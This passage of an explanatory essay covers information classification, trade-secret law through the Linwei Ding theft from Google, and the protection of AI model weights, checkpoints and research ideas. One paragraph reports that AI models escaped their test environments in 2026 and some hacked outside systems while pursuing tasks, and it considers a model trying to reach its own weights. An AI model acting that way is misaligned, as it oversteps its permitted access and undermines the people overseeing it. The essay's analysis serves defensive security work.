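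That calculation depends heavily on the $50 cost of a needless marking. A needless label can also keep a warning from someone who could have acted on it, and that harm may be just as permanent as a leak. If this raises the average cost of a needless marking to $500, the engineer should mark the paragraph only when the chance is above 33%. Needless labels can also weaken security, because people who see Secret on lunch arrangements may become careless with documents that need the label. The objection is strong for a single paragraph about a weapon's weak point, but it is a much weaker argument for a policy covering tens of millions of documents, especially when nobody knows what the needless labels cost.

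### Software that suggests or checks labels

Many agencies already have marking tools in their email programs. The user chooses a level and a source, and the tool fills in the banner, the paragraph markings and the block that names the source. The oversight office recommends these tools, which should prevent many of the clerical faults that its inspectors find. But the tools don't check the chosen level against the email's content, so a user who chooses the wrong level will get a correctly formatted label with the wrong level on it.

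Language models could go further by comparing each paragraph with the guide. The government's reported trials have mostly been for declassification. In 2025, the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools that speed up parts of the agency's release process, and the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security described testing AI models on real data to see which could help reviewers. The board's account includes no accuracy figures. In November 2026, the Defense Department introduced a system to help manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

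Accuracy would be difficult to measure fairly. If 100 of 1,000 test paragraphs are secret, a program that calls every paragraph unclassified is right 90% of the time but misses every secret. Testers need to report missed secrets and needless markings separately. They also need a reliable set of correct answers. Old labels aren't reliable enough, because if people over-classified the test documents, a model that repeats their mistakes will get a perfect score. Testers would do better to have several experienced classifiers use the guide to label the paragraphs independently, and to record where they disagree.

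Even when labels are correct, other software has to follow them. A software assistant that searches all of an agency's files needs to check both a document's label and whether the person asking may read it. If the assistant summarises a Secret memo, someone has to make sure that it carries the label over to the summary.

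## How companies classify their secrets and how courts test it

Most large companies classify information too, usually at three or four levels that they choose themselves. The level can become evidence if someone steals a document, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

### Levels, owners and labels

Many companies follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors can certify that they meet it. The standard lists security controls, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to carry them out. In the 2022 editions, one control is to keep an inventory of information and other assets, with an owner for each. Another is to classify information by its need for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and by what customers and other interested parties require. A third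 is to set labelling procedures that fit the classification scheme. A company can leave out a control if it records why.

The standards don't dictate the levels. ISO/IEC 27002 gives an example with four, which run from information whose disclosure would do no harm to information whose disclosure could threaten the organisation's survival. The food wholesaler might adopt this version:

| Level | Example | Who may read it | Handling |
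|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Delivery area | Anyone | No limits |
| Internal | Staff handbook | All staff | Keep off public websites |
| Confidential | Prices agreed with each restaurant | Sales and accounts staff | Store only on company systems |
| Restricted | Plan to buy a competitor | Six named people | No forwarding; the owner approves each reader |

The sales director would own the price agreements, choose their classification level and decide who may read them. The technician who runs the server could do this too, but probably doesn't know what a rival would do with the prices. The owner can also lower the level once the prices have expired, which nobody else has much reason to do.

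ISO/IEC 27002 acknowledges that labels can help a thief find the files worth taking. But staff can't follow a handling rule if they don't know it applies, so the labels are usually worth that risk.

A company has fewer ways to enforce its classification levels than a government. It can check applicants' references and sometimes criminal records, but it can't put them through a state investigation and grant them a clearance. It can dismiss an employee who leaves a restricted folder on a train, but such carelessness isn't normally a crime. A US official who knowingly takes classified documents home can go to prison.

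Companies also tend to give many more people access than government agencies do. Technology companies, for example, let staff search one another's documents so that teams can reuse each other's work. A company measures harm mainly in money. Both leaks and the delays caused by secrecy cost it money, so it has a better reason than an agency to keep its top classification level small. But it has little financial reason to count harm to anyone else.

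### The reasonable-measures test

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property contains similar conditions, so companies in most countries face some version of them.

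Lawyers care about labels because of the first test. Suppose a salesperson leaves the wholesaler and takes the price agreements to a rival. The wholesaler can show that it treated the agreements as secret if they carried a Confidential label, only sales and accounts staff could open them, and the salesperson had signed a promise to keep them private. The rival's lawyers will say that the wholesaler didn't think the agreements were secret if they sat unlabelled in a folder that the van drivers could read.

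A company's measures to protect its secrets only have to be reasonable. A court can't require that they worked, because a theft case reaches court only after they have failed. But a company can weaken its own case by labelling too much. If it marks routine documents such as lunch menus "Confidential", the same label on a chip design is weaker evidence that anyone considered how sensitive the design was. A strict written policy that staff ignore may be worse than a less strict one they follow, because the defence can quote it to show that the company didn't follow its own rules.

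### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding tested these points on an AI developer's secrets. Google hired Ding in 2019 as an engineer on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors charged 105 of them, about one in 12, as trade secrets.

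These documents described how Google designs its own AI chips, how it connects thousands of them into one supercomputer, and how its software divides work among them. While still at Google, Ding agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, then founded another, Zhisuan, and told investors it could replicate Google's computing platform.

Prosecutors had to prove that Google's precautions were reasonable, so the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists them at length. Guards and badge readers controlled the buildings. Staff needed a recognised device and a second proof of identity to log in, and software recorded file transfers. Google limited network access for employees travelling in China. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement and took security training. The indictment also states that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees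 whose jobs related to them.

The defence disputed that last claim. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). One of the lawyers, Grant Fondo, said of Google's labelling system that "no one seemed to know what the system was". In the opening statements, the defence had also pointed to a cartoon labelled Confidential and to technology that Google had already published in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

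The prosecution and defence may both have been right about access, if they were referring to different documents. But limiting a document to 160,000 people does very little to prevent theft, because any of them could be the thief. The labels seem to have had the same two faults as government labels, with some documents marked needlessly and others not marked at all.

Stricter access limits might not have stopped Ding, though, because Ding's job required access to confidential information about the data centres. They could have reduced how much else Ding could collect.

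### How the documents left

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Ding did this with 129 files on 21 May 2022 alone, according to The Wire China, whose reporter attended the trial.

Google's monitoring software, WebProtect, was meant to flag suspicious uploads. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that it relied on clues such as who had written a document and which internal folder it came from. Copying the text into a new note removed those clues.

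Each note should have kept the classification level of its source, as in derivative classification, but Google's software relied on information that a dishonest writer could remove by copying and pasting. Software that compared the words in outgoing files with Google's confidential documents might have worked better, but it would also have had to read the text in the 4,374 screenshots in Ding's files.

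The volume of activity made the problem harder. The software that tracks uploads and downloads at Google records about six million events a day, so Ding's 129 files on that day in May would have been about one event in 46,000. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would produce around 6,000 false alarms a day. Reliable labels would let investigators start with transfers of the most sensitive documents.

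In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files to a personal account. An investigator called Ding, who denied having plans to leave and signed a statement that all the copies were gone. The investigator then closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads. Ding was in China at the time of the call, while an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at work. Google had an automatic alert for a login from one place and a badge swipe in another, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

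Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour and searched the old logs, which contained the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It didn't lock the laptop until the next morning. By then Ding had deleted thousands of the PDF files from it, and the logs recorded those deletions too.

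Google's records were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but no one noticed it for about 19 months. The obvious improvement would have been to search an employee's full upload history at the first warning, before accepting a signed promise, which takes much less effort than watching six million events a day.

The agreements and training didn't deter Ding, but they probably made it harder for him to claim ignorance. In August 2022, the chairman of the first Chinese company asked Ding about Google's internal document library and whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the requirements covered the documents but not what a person still knew after leaving the job. That distinction largely explains why research know-how is harder to protect than files.

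### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secret. The theft verdicts mean the jury accepted Google's measures as reasonable for at least some documents in each category, but they don't show which measures persuaded it. The jury may have thought the labeling was poor but the guards, logins and signed agreements were enough.

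The two sides' experts disagreed about the value of the documents. The government's witness said the technology was extremely valuable to competitors and wasn't public (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*). The defence's witness, Steve Novak, said nobody could copy Google's system from the 105 documents, but accepted that competitors would value some of the information (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Novak's concession mattered because a trade secret must have some value to others but doesn't have to be a complete set of instructions.

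The espionage convictions didn't last. They required prosecutors to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. The prosecutors' evidence came mostly from autumn 2023, when Ding courted state-linked customers and applied to a government talent programme, but the uploads had ended that spring. At a June hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from Ding's actions in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

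Prosecutors argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023 when he downloaded the same files to a personal laptop. Judge Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that in August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because he found that no rational jury could have been sure Ding had the required intent. The seven theft convictions stood.

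On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding has appealed, and in October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

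The sentence was light, given that each theft count carried up to ten years. This may be partly because prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the documents to anyone. The case suggests that criminal law is a poor substitute for spending on security. Google won on the point that mattered most to it, that the documents were its trade secrets, but the sentence came more than four years after the first upload.

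### Leaks of things other than model weights

Ding was convicted over chip designs and data-centre software. An AI developer that reserved its top classification level for model weights would have excluded all of this material from that level, even though a competitor could use it to train its own models more cheaply. Two recent leaks exposed material that such a developer would be even more likely to overlook.

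The first came from a contractor. AI developers pay outside companies to write and grade the examples their models learn from, and the instructions they give these companies can reveal what a developer thinks its model does badly. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which did such work for Google, Meta and xAI, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open. Several were manuals Google had marked confidential. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

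Google had labelled those manuals correctly, but the label had no effect on the contractor's sharing settings. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends that agreements with other organisations cover how each will interpret the other's classification levels. An inventory that lists only files on the developer's own servers would miss the contractor's copies, and nobody at the developer would be responsible for checking who could open them.

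The second leak happened in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included an extra file in an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anyone could use the file to recover the tool's source code, roughly half a million lines, and people quickly copied the code to other sites. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials.

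Anthropic itself sent the code out through its normal release process, so no intruder had to get past its defences. A list of assets that covered only secret files would omit that process, but MITRE advises considering anything with direct access to a crown jewel, which would include it. A release check that blocks unexpected files costs little compared with guarding a data centre.

Neither leak seems to have done the company involved lasting damage, so they are weak evidence that training manuals or a tool's source code need the same protection as weights. Claude Code's users already had a working, though not readable, copy of the program, and a rival would learn less from its source code than from the model behind it. Confidential is probably the right level for the source code, and Restricted for the weights. The code still needs an owner who checks what goes into each release.

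## Setting and keeping a level for model weights

A developer can easily choose the Restricted label for model weights, but it is harder to decide which files the label covers, because training keeps producing new ones, and when the label should end.

RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, called them the crown jewels of an AI organisation's work because they combine all the data, research and computing power that went into the model. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights doesn't have to repeat any of that work or spending. The thief still needs computers to run the model and its architecture (the structure it had before training), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens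 (pieces of words), so a stolen model could write a million words for less than $7.

A thief who runs the stolen model on a computer the developer doesn't control also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer can block dangerous requests and ban the people who make them only on its own product.

### How long it takes to copy two terabytes

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 4.4 hours at a gigabit a second.

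This helps defenders because a transfer that fills a fast connection for four hours is much easier to notice than Linwei Ding's uploads, which were hard to pick out from everything else that Google's software recorded. An alarm based on volume also works without a label, so a thief can't get past it by copying the contents into a new file. RAND assumed in 2024 that models would keep growing, which would make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

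A thief can shrink the file, though, by rounding each number so that it takes four bits instead of 16. Developers do the same to run models more cheaply, and the model usually loses only a little of its ability. Ordinary compression saves little space, because most of the digits in the weights look random.

| Copy | Size | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
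| Original, 16 bits per number | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Rounded to 4 bits per number | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |

Over the fastest connection, the rounded copy would finish transferring before most security teams had read the alert. So the developer needs a limit on how much data can leave, as well as an alarm.

A patient thief would send the file slowly. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion requests a day and each answer takes 4 kilobytes. The company then sends out 4 terabytes of normal data daily, twice the size of the model. A thief who adds 20 gigabytes a day increases the total by only half a percent and has the rounded copy in 25 days. The theft is easier to spot on an individual server. If 1,000 servers share the work, each normally sends about 4 gigabytes a day, and the one the thief uses sends six times as much as the others.

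None of this helps against someone who can plug in a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. In October 2026, as Anthropic was building more of its own data centres, it added a goal on their physical security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its security and safety goals.

### Theft without an outage, and imitation without theft

If someone copies a model's weights, the developer can still serve its customers, so a business impact analysis based on outages would record no downtime and therefore no harm. The developer has to rate confidentiality separately and count harm to people outside the company, which may exceed its own lost sales. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and European law, defines severe harm in unusually specific terms. The definition includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to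 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Two officials could still disagree about whether a model might do that, but they would be applying the same threshold, which isn't always true of "exceptionally grave damage".

Organizations usually protect a sensitive asset by limiting who can read it. This is harder with weights because thousands of servers may need them at once. However, researchers can use a model without being able to copy its weights, whereas they can't use a secret report without reading it. Partly for this reason, RAND considered weights easier to secure than the architecture, and it recommended interfaces that let people use the weights but resist copying. OpenAI lists several related controls for its unreleased models, including encryption, approval by more than one person, and limits on how fast anyone can send requests to the model.

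Someone can also take part of a model's value without taking any file. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. A company can do this with its own models to make a cheaper version, and a rival can do it by signing up as a customer. A million answers of 600 words each are about 3.6 gigabytes of text, less than 0.2% of the size of the weights. The copy will probably be worse than the original, especially on tasks the rival didn't ask about.

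A classification level for the weights doesn't stop distillation. To do that, the developer has to look for suspicious customers, which is a different job with different staff. Anthropic separated the two problems in October 2024, when it removed protection against distillation from ASL-2, its basic security standard. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the models under that standard hadn't reached potentially harmful capabilities, though distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

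### One run, a hundred checkpoints

Suppose a training run takes 100,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and the software saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. For the trillion-parameter model, the resulting 100 checkpoints would fill 200 terabytes, or several times that if the software also saves the extra numbers needed to resume training.

Companies rarely publish how many checkpoints they save, but some research groups do. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 language models, with 154 checkpoints of each. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, and the group saved its weights once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. That makes 2,464 sets of weights from a project whose largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

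If an official spent 20 minutes deciding on a level for each checkpoint, the job would take 821 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The official would also have to choose the level before anyone knew what the model could do, because a checkpoint needs protection as soon as the software saves it and testing comes later. Testing each checkpoint properly would take far longer than 20 minutes, and most checkpoints will never be used.

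Governments solved a similar problem with derivative classification, in which a new document takes its level from its sources. An AI developer could write inheritance rules along the same lines:

1. Before a run starts, an authorised person sets a level for the whole run, based on the most capable model it might produce.
2. Every checkpoint gets that level automatically, or the level of the most sensitive data used in training if that is higher.
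3. Any model made from a checkpoint starts at the checkpoint's level or higher.
4. If tests show that a model is more dangerous than expected, the level of the whole run goes up at once.
5. Only an authorised person can lower a level, and only for a version that someone has tested.

An authorised person then makes perhaps a dozen decisions a year instead of thousands, and software does the rest.

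Model weights differ from paper documents in two important ways. First, lowering their level requires tests, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and see that a secret has been left out, as an engineer can by comparing a memo with the guide. Second, a summary of a Secret report can't normally contain more than the report did, but a model with more training can do things its parent couldn't. The level inherited from the parent is therefore a minimum, and someone still has to check whether the new model needs a higher one.

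For the same reason, if tests show that a base model is harmless enough for a lower level, the models derived from it should keep their old level until someone has tested them too.

The rules only work if the software records which files each model came from. Encryption can then help enforce the level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company took to secure Astra and similar models internally. An encrypted checkpoint stays encrypted if someone renames it or moves it to another folder. The protection is weakest when the model is in use, because the model has to be readable in a computer's memory to run. Anyone who can copy it from there gets an unencrypted file with no label.

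### Early checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and distilled models

The checkpoint from step 1,000 of a 100,000-step run can barely produce a coherent sentence, but under the inheritance rules it has the same level as the finished model. That level is too high for the checkpoint on its own, but a thief who also had the code and data could use it to continue the training. If the whole run costs $100 million and every step costs the same, the checkpoint from step 1,000 saves the thief $1 million and the one from step 80,000 saves $80 million. There is no obvious point between those steps where the level should change.

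A developer could test a few checkpoints and give everything before the last harmless one a lower level, but deleting most of them is simpler. If the developer keeps every tenth checkpoint after the run ends, it has ten to guard instead of 100. Researchers who study how abilities develop during training will object, since Pythia's checkpoints exist for that kind of study. They may be right about a particular run, but they should then have to say which checkpoints they need.

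Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for example to make it better at law or to stop it answering dangerous questions. A version trained to refuse dangerous questions probably doesn't deserve a lower level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a real improvement for a product, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune them again to remove the refusals, at very little cost compared with training. The level should therefore depend on what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

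A fine-tuned model can also need a higher level than its base model. If a developer trains a model on a hospital's patient records or on unpublished research about viruses, someone may be able to recover some of that material from the weights. This is why the rule is that a model inherits its level from its data as well as from its base model. If anyone can download the base model's weights, the fine-tuned model inherits no level from them, so its level depends on the data and the tests.

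Some methods of fine-tuning leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a separate file. If the changes come to 1% of a 2-terabyte model, that file is 20 gigabytes, which a thief could send in under three minutes at a gigabit a second. The file is useless without the base model, so it needs less protection unless the thief already has the base model or can download it.

Distilled models are the worst fit, because the small model shares no weights with the large one and has only learned from its answers. It would be absurd for every answer to carry the large model's level, since any email a customer wrote with a chatbot's help would then inherit it. But if answers carry no level, an employee could distil the company's best model over a few weeks and leave with an unlabelled imitation. A workable compromise is to start a model trained on a large number of another model's answers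 at that model's level, and to remove the level once testers have shown that the dangerous abilities didn't transfer. The company will usually want to test a distilled model before selling it anyway. The rule is rough, and someone has to decide what counts as a large number.

### Capability thresholds as the first decision

All of these rules need a starting level. Large AI developers already do something close to original classification in their published safety policies, which set capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Developers consider what someone could do with the model, much as a government official classifying a document considers what damage would follow if an enemy read it.

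METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven covered the security of weights, including all nine that set capability thresholds, so tying weight security to capability thresholds was normal practice by the end of 2025.

Three of the largest developers do it as follows. The Google DeepMind entry is for version 3.0 of its framework, the version METR used in its comparison.

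| Developer | Threshold | Consequence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, Anthropic's current protections |
| Anthropic | Able to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse |
| Anthropic | Able to replace its researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research and records of all critical development work |
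| OpenAI | High: significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Security controls during development |
| OpenAI | Critical: opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level: the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path | Protection against more sophisticated thieves as capabilities grow |

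The thresholds are more concrete than "serious damage" because a tester can check whether a model helps a biology student with a laboratory procedure, and can repeat the test on the next model. But the thresholds don't cover commercial loss. A model worth billions to a competitor would fall below every threshold in the table if it didn't help anyone make a weapon, so a developer still has to rate the commercial loss separately and use whichever level is higher.

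Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from a government's classification policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. A classification level works in much the same way, in that nobody may keep a Secret file in an unlocked drawer. The security safeguards called for weights to be highly protected against non-state attackers.

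The 2026 policy keeps the thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can stand in for weapons experts, the policy recommends that developers make it unlikely that theft, even by well-resourced groups, would lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's own commitment is to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It argues that if one developer stops to improve its security while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace. That may be true, but the policy allows the assessed danger to go up a level without a promise of a matching increase in security.

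In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic had already narrowed its promise about insiders in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the product's safeguards than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The second argument is fair, though limited. The first is incomplete, because a single thief can post the weights online, giving large numbers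 of people an unguarded model.

The policies also name who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk assessments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. These people resemble officials with classification authority. But unlike an official who marks a report Secret, a company can lose money by putting its new model above a threshold, because it may have to delay selling it.

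### A level before the tests are finished

OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time in August 2026. It had defined Critical capabilities well before then, but a 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified what it would do in response to them.

On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists its immediate measures: stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of those jobs were still paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development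 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

Astra had a provisional level based on doubt for 25 days. OpenAI's governance framework also treats a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule it out. Under the US rules for government secrets, an official with significant doubt must choose the lower level. Choosing the higher level makes more sense for weights, because a stolen copy is permanent, while doubt about a model usually lasts only weeks because tests can settle it. A government document might keep a mistaken level for decades.

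The higher level still takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, partly because of a separate security incident, and estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If every new model automatically got the highest level, staff would have a stronger reason to finish the tests quickly than to do them well.

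Raising a level also can't protect copies that were stolen before the change. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, but training had already produced versions of Astra by then. There is no sign that anyone stole one, but if someone had, the encryption would have come too late. The inheritance rules therefore set a level before the run starts, when there are no test results. A developer could begin with the level of its best existing model and go one higher if the new run uses much more computing power or a promising new method. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High for cyber capabilities, so this rule might well have put Astra at Critical from the first checkpoint.

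Release dates are a poor guide to when protection should begin, because a developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not released or even announced. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were already using the more capable one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In November, the company said it had limited internal use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

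### RAND's five security levels

A capability threshold marks how dangerous a model is, but doesn't specify how well its weights should be protected. RAND tried to define those levels of protection in a 2024 report. It interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. It then listed ways to steal weights, asked the experts how feasible each was for each group, and described five security levels to match. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations.

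The British classification scheme also takes the attacker into account, but RAND's levels are more useful to an engineer because they come with lists of security measures. The feasibility scores are less reliable than they look because they are rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and they sometimes disagreed considerably.

Developers still use RAND's scale as a common vocabulary. Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can replace weapons experts or automate research, but it doesn't promise to meet that level itself. The required security would also depend on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, so a developer wouldn't have to defend against competitors that are bound by one.

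Anthropic's roadmap suggests that the higher levels are hard to reach. In May 2026, the company doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it hadn't focused on matching physical security. Its broad programme to harden its systems against theft is due in July 2027. Anthropic also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year, so it may need the stronger protection before it is in place.

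The descriptions of the attackers have probably gone out of date faster than the lists of defences. In 2024, RAND's experts judged what a criminal gang could do with human hackers. OpenAI now says that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A gang with a model like that might manage attacks that the experts thought only a state could carry out. A developer that still aims for level 3 because it expects attacks from criminals should check whether that level would stop the criminals it faces today.

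The model can also be an attacker. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into outside systems while pursuing their assigned task. A model running on a computer with access to the system that stores its weights can try to break into that system. Anthropic now counts AI systems as well as people among the insiders it wants to monitor. A sensible rule for any highly rated model is to give the running copy no permission to read or move its own weights.

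### When the level should fall

A model loses value to a thief when anyone can download one that is just as good. How soon that happens is uncertain and probably varies by ability. In a hypothetical case, downloadable models might catch up with the best closed ones three months after release in most abilities but take six months in hacking.

If a developer finishes training a leading model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June, a free model will match it overall around the start of September and in hacking around the start of December. So the weights need their strongest protection for about nine months after training, compared with the standard ten years for a US government secret.

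Such a short life makes limits on outgoing data more valuable. If the developer allows no more than 5 gigabytes a day of unexplained traffic from the servers that hold the weights, a thief needs 100 days to remove a copy of about half a terabyte. A thief who starts on the day of release finishes a little after the free model has caught up, but one who starts on 1 March has the weights by about 9 June, when they are still very valuable. The months before release therefore deserve the most attention, although the model isn't earning money yet.

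A fixed date on the label would be a mistake, though, because nobody knows how long the gap will be, and it could widen if the companies that give their weights away stop doing so. Average scores can also hide the ability that matters. A free model might equal the developer's in mathematics and office work but be much weaker in virology, and if the level was set because of virology, it should stay. It is better to compare models on the tests that were used to set the level. The label could read "until a downloadable model passes the same tests", much as a naval exercise stays Secret until the ships return to port. The developer could review the label every three months to check whether any model has passed.

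Even then, the old weights may reveal things that the free model doesn't. A rival might infer the architecture or a training method that the developer still uses, or use the old model to find tricks that work on its successor. If the model learned from customers' files, those files still need protection after a competitor has caught up. The developer can lower the level set for dangerous capability and keep a separate level for these other risks, which is another reason to record why a file got its level.

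Lowering a level is also much less drastic than publishing. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. A developer that moves an old checkpoint to a lower level can move it back if a tester discovers a previously missed ability.

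## Protecting research ideas that fit in a sentence

A developer can count its checkpoints, encrypt them and delete the ones it doesn't need, but it can't do this with an idea. Suppose a researcher finds that a model learns faster if it sees the hardest examples last. Within a week, the idea is in the training code, a planning document, two slides and a chat thread, and 30 people know it, including one who is about to join a rival. An inventory could list the code and the document, but restricting access to them wouldn't stop those people from sharing the idea.

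Any method that begins with a list of assets has this problem. Government classification works better than a dependency map here, because officials classify information rather than particular files, and a classification guide can cover a topic in any form. But someone still has to decide that an idea should be classified, and nobody knows whether it is worth protecting until someone has tested it. By then, everyone who helped with the test knows the idea.

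Some of the most valuable ideas are very short. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The figure is plausible, since an idea that makes training 1.25 times as efficient saves $100 million on a run that would otherwise cost $500 million.

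Failed experiments can be worth stealing too. A company that learns its rival wasted four months on a method can avoid spending the same time on it, but hardly anyone would put a failed experiment on a list of assets.

### Six characteristics and two examples

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their 2026 RAND report, describe an insight by six characteristics. Four of them affect how hard it is to protect:

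- *Size*: how much a thief has to copy or remember.
- *Access*: how many people need the insight for their work.
- *Medium*: where it exists, such as in code, documents or memory.
- *Observability*: whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product.

The other two affect how much a thief would want the insight. *Transferability* is how easily it works on other models and hardware. *Shelf life* is how long it stays valuable before it becomes obsolete or someone else finds it.

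One insight that fits in a sentence is a rule for planning training runs. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model or use more data, and has to decide how to divide the increase between the two. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published advice that favoured larger models. In March 2022, a team at DeepMind published a better rule, which is to increase both in equal proportion. It is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained with it. This example assumes that DeepMind had instead kept the rule secret. An invented example, for contrast, is a training system of 40,000 lines of code that keeps thousands of one company's chips working together.

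| Characteristic | Chinchilla rule | Training system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | 40,000 lines of code |
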